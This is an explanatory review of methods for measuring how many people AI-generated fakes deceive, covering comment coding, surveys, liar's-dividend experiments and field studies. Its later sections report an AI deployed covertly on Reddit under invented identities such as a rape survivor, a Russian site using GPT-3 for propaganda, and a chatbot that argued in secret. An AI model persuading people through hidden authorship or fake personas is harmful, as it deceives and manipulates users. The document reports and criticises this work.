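For *The illusion of reality* (2025), Márk Miskolczi of Corvinus University of Budapest collected 11,547 comments on 146 AI-generated images from 12 Facebook pages. He removed those that seemed to come from bots or made no sense, which left 8,922. The table shows some of his categories, with other ways to read the comments.

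| Type of comment | Number | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday wishes | 1,980 | Belief, habit or a wish for company |
| "Amen" | 510 | Belief, or a prayer that does not depend on the picture being real |
| Jokes that Miskolczi coded as believing the content | 190 | Belief, or just a joke |
| Remarks that the picture is AI-generated or fake | 269 | Disbelief |
| Criticism of other commenters for being fooled | 151 | Disbelief |
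| Ironic remarks suggesting that the writer recognised the fake | 16 | Disbelief |

The last three rows add up to 436 comments, or about 5%. The other 95% did not clearly express disbelief, but they cannot all count as evidence of deception. One joke in the "believing" category reads "Nice cake! My grandma used to make meatloaf", which someone could write about a cake they knew to be fake. Miskolczi also counted most categories with keyword searches, which can miss sarcasm. Setionago (2026) notes in *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* that the study cannot establish how many users believed the images or how many were being ironic.

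In *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook* (Dolan, 2026), Miskolczi says that many people commented to connect with others, get a reply or feel less alone. He also thinks that supportive comments, including those from bots, make a post look more genuine to the next person. If so, commenters influence one another, and their birthday wishes can't be counted as independent judgments of the picture.

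Removing bots can introduce errors too. Miskolczi excluded a comment if it or its author showed at least two of ten warning signs, such as repeating the same phrase under different posts or having very few friends. A lonely person who writes "Happy birthday" under every picture could show both of these signs, so the filter may have removed comments from some of the people most likely to be deceived. Nobody outside the study has tested the filter's accuracy.

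Comments on political fakes are also hard to interpret, because commenters may be responding to the recording, the caption or the person who posted it. Mohamed examined replies to a March 2024 post on X that contained an AI-generated recording of General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, and a caption accusing him of ordering attacks on civilians. Mohamed coded 82.1% of the 106 most-liked replies as distrusting and 9.4% as trusting.

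The "distrusting" category covered both replies that rejected the recording and replies that rejected the story around it, so the recording may have fooled more than the one in ten commenters whose replies were trusting. Some commenters apparently accepted that the general had said the words, but defended what he said. The published percentages imply that about 24 replies fell into this group. Adding them to the ten trusting replies gives 34 out of 106, or 32%. This figure is uncertain because Mohamed included in the group some replies that disputed the caption without mentioning whether the recording was real. Only about 15 replies said that it was fabricated. Most of the distrust seems to have come from people's opinions of the general or of the person who posted the recording, and those opinions might not protect them from a fake that suits their politics.

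The same label can mean opposite things under different posts. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although it was authentic. Mohamed coded 91.4% of 105 replies as distrusting, but these commenters distrusted Ardol's denial and believed the recording.

### Why commenters are not typical viewers

Mohamed warns that people who comment may be more political or more vocal than those who only watch. Choosing the most-liked replies adds to the problem, because other active users approved of them.

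The percentage of comments that show belief can be very different from the percentage of viewers who were deceived. Suppose 100,000 people see a fake and 30% believe it. If it shows a child whose birthday everyone forgot, believers may be more likely to comment. If 1% of them do, compared with 0.2% of everyone else, believers will leave 300 comments and the rest will leave 140, so 68% of the comments will show belief. If the fake is political and angers the people who see through it, the rates may be reversed. Believers will then leave 60 comments and the rest will leave 700, so only 8% will show belief, even though the fake deceives 30,000 people in both cases.

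Collecting more comments would not remove the bias. To correct for it, researchers would need to know how likely believers and disbelievers are to comment, which they cannot learn from the comments alone.

### Correcting for coding errors

Even among commenters, the share coded as believers is not the true share, because coders make mistakes. The correction for imperfect AI detectors works here too. It needs the coders' sensitivity, the share of actual believers whom they code as believers, and their specificity, the share of non-believers whom they code as non-believers (one minus the false-alarm rate):

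true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose coders identify comments that show belief with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If they code 20% of the comments on one fake as showing belief, the true share is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or 16.7%. If they code 12% of the comments on another fake as showing belief, the true share is 3.3%. After correction, the first fake appears to have fooled five times as many commenters as the second, rather than fewer than twice as many.

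With these error rates, coders would label 10% of comments as showing belief even if nobody believed the fake, so the 9.4% of replies in Sudan coded as trusting could all be coding errors. Mohamed's actual error rates are unknown. If the specificity were 0.95, the same 9.4% would correspond to a true share of about 7%.

The correction also magnifies random error. In a sample of 100 comments, an observed share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The formula here divides by 0.6, which widens the margin to about 13 points, before allowing for any uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity.

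To estimate those two numbers, researchers need to know what some of the commenters really believed, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them. Agreement between coders is not enough, because they can all make the same mistake, such as reading "Amen" as a sign of belief. The error rates also have to apply to the comments being studied. Coders who classify explicit verdicts in a Reddit forum well may do much worse on birthday wishes.

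### What engagement can measure, and how to add belief

Engagement data are useful for measuring how a post spread. Views measure its reach and set an upper limit on how many people the post itself deceived, although copies may reach others. Share times show how fast it spread, and so how long moderators had to respond. Account data show who spread it. In the study by Drolsbach and colleagues, for example, accounts that published AI-generated posts had an average of about 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for accounts that published other misleading posts.

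Follower counts have become a weaker guide to who sees a post. DiResta and Goldstein report that posts from pages users did not follow made up 24% of views in Facebook's feed in late 2023, up from 8% in mid-2021. They suspect that Facebook's algorithm promotes AI images because the images are likely to attract reactions. If so, even a mocking comment can help a fake reach people who will believe it. People who share an image they know is fake can therefore contribute to deception, as well as to the reputational harm a fake can do even when viewers recognise it.

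To estimate deception, researchers have to combine engagement data with a separate measure of belief. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) did this for news stories on Twitter. They used surveys to estimate how likely different people were to believe a story, and Twitter data to estimate who had seen it. They then estimated how many users had seen the story and were likely to believe it.

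As a simplified example, suppose a story reached 10,000 people with extreme political views, 40% of whom would believe it, and 90,000 moderates, 10% of whom would. The estimated number of believers is 4,000 + 9,000, or 13,000. A survey of the general public could give the wrong total, because the people who see a story often differ from the public as a whole. Tokita and colleagues found that users with extreme views were more likely both to see false news and to believe it.

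A more direct method would be a short poll on the platform. Soon after an item starts to spread, the platform could choose random samples of people who shared it and people who only saw it, and ask both groups whether they think the event happened. It could also ask the sharers why they shared it. The sharers' answers would show what a share of that item usually means, and the viewers' answers would cover people who never react. The platform would also need a comparison group of similar people who had not seen the item:

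people deceived ≈ people who saw the item × (share who believe among viewers − share who believe among non-viewers)

If 200,000 people saw the item, and 40% of viewers and 10% of similar non-viewers believe the claim, the item deceived about 60,000 people.

A poll should appear after people share an item, because an earlier poll could change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time*, participants who had to give reasons for their judgments became less willing to share headlines they had first thought were true. Some people will ignore the poll, and some who were fooled may claim they knew all along, particularly if a correction has already appeared.

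## What surveys can show about exposure, belief and distrust

Surveys can reach people who saw a fake but never liked, shared or commented on it. Most engagement counts leave these people out. Some surveys ask whether people worry about AI fakes, some whether they remember seeing one, and some whether they believe a particular false claim. Only the last kind of question comes close to measuring deception.

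### Worry about AI fakes

Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,591 American adults and found that 85% thought it likely or very likely that AI-generated political content would spread misleading information about that year's elections. The share was above 80% whatever the respondents' party. Respondents were predicting what would circulate, and their prediction could have come true without anyone believing the AI-generated content.

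Marist Poll also asked people to name the biggest threat to safe and secure elections. Misleading information was named by 26%, down from 35% in January 2020. Part of the fall probably reflects growing worry about voter fraud and voter suppression, which were competing answers. Still, the share fell over six years in which AI fakes became much easier to make.

People can also learn to worry from the news without ever seeing a fake. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports that a quick search of five popular American news sites in March 2021 returned 11,700 articles about deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat" or "danger". Yet in an earlier experiment cited in the paper, only 4.1% of participants had seen a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama.

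Other polls measure how well people think they can detect or verify AI-generated content. More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in September 2025 that they were not confident they could detect it, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Low confidence may protect people if it leads them to check a post before believing it.

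### Remembering a fake

In October 2024, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,001 registered voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. MacKenzie reports in *Fifty-five percent of voters say they’ve seen AI misinformation this election* that 55% said they had come across AI-generated fake information during the presidential campaign. Some may have seen it only in news stories that exposed it as fake.

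A poll for Scripps News two years later seems to measure deception more directly. In *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, Rafferty (2026) reports that many Americans said political adverts using AI had confused or even fooled them. An earlier version of the story gave the figure as 40%.

People can report that an advert fooled them only if they have since found out, so the share who report it can rise while the number still deceived falls. Suppose a fake advert fools 300 out of 1,000 voters, and fact-checks later reach 60 of those 300. Then 6% of voters will say that AI fooled them, while 240 still believe the advert. If better fact-checks reach 240 of the 300, the survey figure rises to 24%, although only 60 people are still deceived.

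Some respondents will make the opposite mistake, blaming AI for an advert that an editor altered by hand or deciding that a genuine advert was AI-generated.

### Invented headlines

Memory is unreliable even when pollsters ask about a specific item. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) measured how often people falsely remember news that never existed. The study covered written fake news, but its method would also work for AI-generated media.

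About three weeks after the election, Gentzkow and a fellow economist showed 1,208 American adults 15 headlines each. Some were true, some were false stories that had circulated, and some were placebos that the researchers had invented. Respondents said whether they recalled seeing each headline before the election and whether they would have thought it was true at the time. Gentzkow said in an interview published by Alabama Public Radio (2017) that they included the placebos because they suspected the recall figures would otherwise be too high.

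About 15% of respondents recalled the average fake headline that had circulated, and about 14% recalled the average invented one. The researchers subtracted one from the other:

remembered exposure = recall of real fakes − recall of invented fakes

They used the difference, which was 1.2 percentage points before rounding, to estimate how many fake stories the average adult had seen and remembered. The fakes in the survey had an average of 0.386 million Facebook shares each, so each million shares corresponded to 0.012 / 0.386, or about 0.03 remembered stories per adult. The fake stories in their database had 38 million shares in total, which gives 0.03 × 38, or about 1.14 stories per adult.

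Without the subtraction, the same calculation would have given about 15 stories per adult, so more than nine-tenths of the apparent exposure was false memory.

The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference reaches up to 2.9 points, which would mean nearly three stories per adult. It also includes zero, so the data are compatible with no remembered exposure. But two estimates that did not rely on memory were similar. Web traffic data gave 0.64 visits to fake news sites per adult in the month around the election, and Facebook shares implied at most about three page visits per adult.

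The method works only if the placebo headlines are as believable as the fake ones that actually circulated. People seem to assume they probably saw a headline somewhere if it is plausible, so dull or absurd placebos would produce too little false recall. Allcott and Gentzkow tested several candidates in a pilot survey and kept those that people found about as believable as the less prominent fakes that had circulated. Subtracting placebo recall also cannot account for stories that people saw and forgot.

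False recall affected reports of belief as well as exposure. About 8% of respondents said they had seen and believed the average fake news story that had actually circulated, but about 8% said the same of the average placebo, a story invented for the survey. Without placebos, the survey would have counted the first 8% as people deceived by fake news.

To adapt the method to AI-generated pictures, researchers would have to show respondents convincing fakes that had never circulated, and some respondents might come to believe them. *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018) found that seeing a false headline once made people rate it as more accurate a week later. Researchers therefore need to tell respondents afterwards which items were fake.

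### Belief in fakes that really circulated

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, has surveyed belief in such claims since June 2025, at first monthly and now quarterly. According to NewsGuard's *Reality Gap Index*, the polling firm YouGov shows 1,000 American adults three widely spread false claims, and they answer "true", "false" or "not sure" to each. They then see accurate information about all three.

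One of the claims in August 2025 concerned AI-generated pictures and videos that appeared to show Donald Trump and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with underage girls. beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims*, quoting NewsGuard's summary, reports that 35% of respondents believed the material was authentic and 38% were unsure.

This is better evidence than a poll on worry or memory, because it concerns belief in particular fakes that had reached the public. But it doesn't show that the fakes deceived 35% of Americans. Respondents judged statements of the claims, and the published method does not include asking whether they had seen the material. The claim was also close to the truth in some respects. Malay Mail (2025) reports that the two men were often photographed partying together, although there seem to be no authentic photographs of them with underage girls.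 Someone who had seen only the genuine party pictures could easily have answered "true".

A placebo claim would help here too. If 25% of respondents answered "true" to an equally plausible claim about pictures that nobody had made, only about 10 of the 35 percentage points could be due to the fakes.

NewsGuard's summary gives a combined figure of 73% for respondents who believed the material was authentic and those who were unsure. But being unsure is not a false belief, and "not sure" is a sensible answer from someone who has never seen the pictures.

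The index is the share of people who believe at least one of the three claims, which can be much higher than the share who believe any particular one. In June 2025 it was 49%, which is the result you would get if 20% of people believed each claim and belief in one was unrelated to belief in the others (1 − 0.8³). NewsGuard's *July’s Reality Gap Index Hits 64* reports the next month's figure under a headline saying that hoaxers "fooled Americans 64% of the time". On the same assumptions, about 29% of people would have believed each claim.

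NewsGuard acknowledges that the index also depends on which claims are popular that month. Two of the most widespread claims that summer were that Trump had declared martial law in Washington and that a moat full of alligators surrounded a detention centre in Florida. Either claim could spread through written rumour alone, so the index does not measure deception by AI.

### Guesses and partisan answers

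Some survey respondents who rate a claim "true" do not believe it. They may be guessing, or they may be answering to support their party or attack the other one, which political scientists call expressive responding.

In a poll that was not about AI, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about a shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April 2026. Ground News (2026) reports that 45% said the shooting was real and 32% were unsure, while 34% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans said it was staged. Some of those Democrats probably believed it, but others may have been expressing their dislike of Trump, and a single question cannot separate the two groups.

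Researchers can reduce insincere answers by paying for accuracy. Suppose they pay $1 for a correct answer and 60 cents for "not sure". Someone who is guessing between "true" and "false" can expect to earn 50 cents, so "not sure" pays better. Someone who is 80% certain can expect to earn 80 cents by choosing "true" or "false", which is more than "not sure" pays. A partisan who knows the truth gives up money by denying it. But payment also encourages people to look up the answer, or to give the answer they think the researchers want.

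Confidence ratings help identify guesses, because respondents who have no idea can say so. They are less useful for detecting expressive responding, because a partisan who gives an insincere answer can also claim to be certain of it.

Another option is to ask the same people again later. Suppose 10% of respondents believe a false claim, 50% know it is false, and 40% have no idea and choose "true" or "false" at random. In the first survey, 30% will answer "true", three times as many as believe it. If the guessers choose at random again in the second survey, only a quarter of them will have answered "true" both times. Adding them to the believers gives 20% who answer "true" twice. Researchers can then estimate the share of believers:

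believers = 2 × share answering "true" twice − share answering "true" the first time

This gives 2 × 20% − 30%, or 10%. In practice, some guessers will remember and repeat their first answer, which makes them look like believers. The first survey may also change what people believe, either by making the claim familiar or by correcting it afterwards.

Surveys should also include true items, because some people are more likely than others to answer "true" to any item. Allcott and Gentzkow found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe false headlines, but they also seemed more likely to believe true ones. The researchers suggest that Republicans may have expected more of the headlines to be true. A survey with only false headlines would have made them look worse at judging news.

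### Disbelief in real footage

True items also show whether people dismiss genuine footage as fake, a harm that counts of deceived people usually miss. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says he worries less about AI duping people than about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake.

During the 2026 war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, seemed to have an extra finger in genuine footage, which led to online speculation that he was dead. Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust* reports that the finger was a trick of the light. Extra fingers were once a common sign of AI-generated images, but generators have improved, according to a PolitiFact (2026) guide that also warns against false accusations of AI use. People who still look for extra fingers will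 catch fewer fakes and may continue to doubt real pictures.

Such mistakes can have serious consequences. Ternovski and colleagues describe how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". According to Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) in *The Liar's Dividend*, a claim that a video showing Gabon's president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

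The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. The Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol sought it when he dismissed his leaked recording as AI-generated. A politician who succeeds deceives people without any AI-generated media, so counting fakes or surveying who believes them would not detect the deception.

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal, in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed that it is hard to know what is true any more. Another accused the politician's opponents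 and called on supporters to back the politician.

The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Form of the scandal | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
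| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| February 2021 | Video | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Video | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Claims that a scandal reported in text was fake substantially reduced opposition to the politician. In February 2021, about 44% of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim that the story was fake. The claims worked on independents and even on supporters of the other party.

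Claims that a video was a deepfake mostly failed, although deepfakes first prompted concern about the liar's dividend. The exception came in the later experiment, when more people had heard of deepfakes. But that experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was probably stronger, so the cause is unclear. Both experiments predate realistic AI video generators, and people who have since seen convincing AI videos may be more willing to accept that an embarrassing clip is fake.

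Three experiments found no clear effect of the claims on beliefs about the scandal. But in another, the researchers asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 36%. They suggest that the earlier questions may have been ambiguous, or that many people's beliefs were weak. Some participants may have supported the politician more without changing their minds about what happened. None of the claims reduced general trust in the media compared with no response.

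It is also unclear how much of the liar's dividend comes from public awareness of fakes, since politicians have always denied scandals. In one experiment with 2,996 people, politicians who claimed that a story was fake won 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. Their advantage over those who simply denied the story was 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. The added harm from claiming that a story is fake may therefore be small, unless plain denials have also become more believable because people know that fakes exist.

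Corrections may help. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gains.

### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

Public warnings about deepfakes could make it easier for liars to dismiss real evidence. Ternovski and colleagues tested this in two online experiments in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Some participants in each group saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

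Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale. The warning made people more suspicious but no better at telling the deepfake from the real video. It raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video.

The other experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that Romney was a Republican, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also reduced the share who said, correctly, that Romney had at some point supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

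These effects may be larger than those of ordinary news coverage, because participants read the warning just before watching the video. Most people hear about deepfakes at other times and may have forgotten the warning when they see a real clip, though they may also hear such warnings many times. The choice of clip matters too, because it is reasonable to be suspicious when a politician says something out of character, although genuine scandals are often surprising as well.

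More detailed teaching may avoid the problem. A general warning gives people a reason to be suspicious but doesn't show them how to tell which videos deserve suspicion. A researcher who worked on a different study reports in the Conway Daily Sun that both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. The short lessons that Geissler and colleagues tested had a similar effect without reducing trust in real images.

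## Experiments on people in their ordinary surroundings

A survey can show that many people believe a false claim, but rarely why. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets a message or a warning, then measure what both groups believe or do in ordinary life. The difference between the groups is a treatment effect, as in a laboratory experiment. But unlike in the laboratory, participants aren't paid to concentrate, they can look things up or ask a friend, and they may not know they are being studied.

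### Why researchers rarely run them

The most direct field experiment on deception would show a convincing fake to half the people in a town and count how many fell for it. No ethics board would allow this if the fake could harm people's finances, health or reputation. Telling participants the truth afterwards would not undo all the harm. Some would already have passed the fake on to people outside the experiment, and others might still be influenced by it, like the participants who relied on a fictional official's confession even though they knew it was a deepfake.

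Consent is another obstacle, because researchers normally have to tell people what they are agreeing to, and someone who expects a fake will look for one. Some employers test staff with simulated scam emails, but few other organisations have that kind of authority over the people they want to study.

Platforms also control who can experiment on them. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that platforms constantly run experiments on their own users but seldom disclose them. During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments that tested changes to how Facebook and Instagram rank and share posts. Such partnerships are rare, and the platform decides which ones happen.

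Researchers can avoid planting fakes by randomly assigning people protection against fakes that already circulate. For example, they could show a warning to a random half of the people who would see a fake anyway. If 25% of the unwarned group believed the fake's claim and 18% of the warned group did, the warning reduced false belief by 7 percentage points. The fake caused at least that much false belief, provided that the warning only undid the fake's effect and did not make people doubt a claim they believed for other reasons. The fake's full effect could be larger, because some people ignore warnings.

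### Where to run an experiment

Condom-Tibau and colleagues compare several designs by asking how each would test whether warning labels make people less likely to share misinformation.

| Design | How it would test the labels | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Participants see posts in a questionnaire and report whether they would share them | Researchers control everything participants see | It records intentions, not behaviour |
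| Simulated feed | Participants browse an imitation platform where they can like and share | Researchers see actual clicks | Participants know it is an experiment, and their friends are not there |
| Browser extension | Volunteers install software that adds labels to their real feed | The posts and the platform are real | Few people install it, and it cannot change what the platform recommends |
| In-platform accounts | Researchers' own accounts publish posts with and without labels | Ordinary users react naturally | Researchers cannot control who sees the posts, and consent is difficult |
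| Platform-run | The platform adds labels for randomly chosen users | It combines realism, control and huge numbers | It needs the platform's approval, and users usually don't know about it |
| Open platform | Users choose a modified app or feed that adds labels | Researchers can change parts of a real platform without a partnership | It takes technical skill, and fewer people use these platforms |

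The paper proposes the last design. Bluesky, for example, lets outsiders build their own versions of its app, feeds and labelling services. Users can consent when they switch to the researchers' version and still see real posts from people they follow.

The researchers scored each design on nine properties, using their own judgement, and gave open-platform experiments a high score for realism. That score seems generous for studies of deception. Their definition of realism includes whether participants resemble the wider population, but people who join a study on Bluesky are likely to differ from most social media users. Asking for consent can also make participants more suspicious. The design suits experiments on labels and feeds better than those that depend on surprise.

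All the designs in the example measure sharing or intentions to share, so researchers studying deception would also have to ask users what they believed.

Labels on AI-generated media are an obvious thing to test live. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling under EU law, notes that researchers have studied the effects of AI labels mainly through user studies, some of which report less engagement with labelled content. But *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which labels that only identified a post as AI-made had little effect on people's intention to engage with it. It also describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, but made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. The labels also made participants more sceptical of true claims paired with labelled AI images.

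If labels change how people judge unlabelled posts, a live test should randomise people rather than posts. Suppose 30% of viewers believe a typical fake when there are no labels. When researchers label half the fakes in a feed, belief falls to 20% for the labelled fakes and rises to 35% for the others. Comparing the two groups of fakes suggests that labels cut belief by 15 points, but comparing the whole feed with one that has no labels shows that average belief fell by only 2.5 points, from 30% to 27.5%.

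### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

The best-known field experiment on AI persuasion took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that lead them to reconsider or modify their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft by researchers linked to the University of Zurich, describes how they secretly posted AI-written replies between November 2024 and March 2025. Software excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI. One version saw only the post. Another also received guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third was trained on comments that had won deltas. For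 each post, the AI wrote 16 replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and an account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Source of comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with guesses about the author | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
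| AI trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The version with personal information outperformed 99% of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year.

The accounts used false identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man who criticised the Black Lives Matter movement, and another as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. About 43% included a claim about the writer's identity, and 65% appealed to personal experience.

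### The missing consent and the withdrawn paper

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In one prompt, they falsely told the model that users had given informed consent.

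According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. According to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September and started the study afterwards.

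The moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. When the moderators asked the university to block publication, it replied that it had no power to do so and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, because it considered the risks minimal. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft, but the paper has never been peer reviewed.

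The harm may extend beyond the people who received the comments. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether users would still trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the forum could work if they did not.

### What the deltas can show

The experiment has advantages over laboratory tests because the people the AI addressed were not paid, could ignore it, and could read competing replies from other users. It is decent evidence that AI comments can get people to openly concede a point when they do not know that AI wrote the comments.

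The comparison with humans is weaker because the researchers randomised only which version of the AI replied. Human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, while the AI wrote a full reply to every post it was assigned and submitted only the best of 16 attempts. The researchers did check that the AI's speed could not explain its lead. A better comparison would have randomly assigned some posts to receive a reply from a skilled human.

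The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts the AI had commented on because those posts had since been deleted, leaving 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas on the remaining posts. Posters who were annoyed or unconvinced may have been more likely to delete their posts. In the worst case, if the AI earned no deltas on the deleted posts, its success rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or about 7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, though far below 18%.

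The forum limits how far the result applies, because people go there to hear opposing arguments and its culture rewards them for admitting that they have changed their minds. Someone scrolling past a political post hasn't asked to hear opposing arguments. A delta can also mean very little. In an example from the draft, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of high-demand subjects gave one to a commenter who suggested raising pay for all teachers. Agreeing with that suggestion didn't require the poster to abandon the original view.

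Deltas do not measure deception either. A poster who believed that a comment came from a real trauma counsellor was deceived even if they awarded no delta, while one who suspected a bot might have awarded a delta because the argument was good. The researchers note that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but people do not always voice their suspicions. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text, so their work does not show whether invented identities won more deltas than honest arguments. Some users also questioned whether all the accounts that replied to the AI belonged to people.

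### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in a less receptive setting. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

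The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to have a political argument.

The small average effect reflects both how often the subject came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. If the policy came up with one participant in 20 and the chatbot then moved that person by 20 points, the average effect would be 1 point. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up will change few minds about a policy people seldom discuss. It is weaker evidence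 about fraud, because a fraudster chooses the subject.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Researchers can also learn from deceivers who change their methods. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional. Most of its articles were there to make the site look genuine while it published more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One was that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of the US Congress.

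Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the wording was suddenly original and the model sometimes left traces of its instructions in the articles, one of which mentioned a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

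The researchers compared 22,889 articles published before and after the switch, between April and November 2023. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as their baseline. Even against this higher baseline, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles per day after adopting AI. Its articles also covered a wider range of topics, with more about guns, crime and international news. The war between Israel and Hamas began less than three weeks after the switch, but the increase in articles about guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

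AI raised the site's output even though its earlier method, copying and pasting, was already quick. The researchers suggest that copying limited the site to a few highly partisan sources, because only their articles had the right slant. With AI, the operators could take a story from almost anywhere and add the slant. They also seem to have used AI to score stories and help choose which to publish.

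The operators chose when to adopt AI, so this is a weaker natural experiment than one that starts with an outside event. They may have hired staff or received more money at the same time, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out other internal changes. The earlier fall in output could also mean the operators were already preparing to relaunch the site.

To measure persuasiveness, the researchers randomly selected ten of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

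This suggests that the operators did not have to give up much quality to publish more. The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI writing, because the sources changed too. The older articles were copied from human writers at partisan outlets, while many of the newer ones were AI rewrites of stories from Fox News and elsewhere. Ten articles per period is also a small sample of what the site published.

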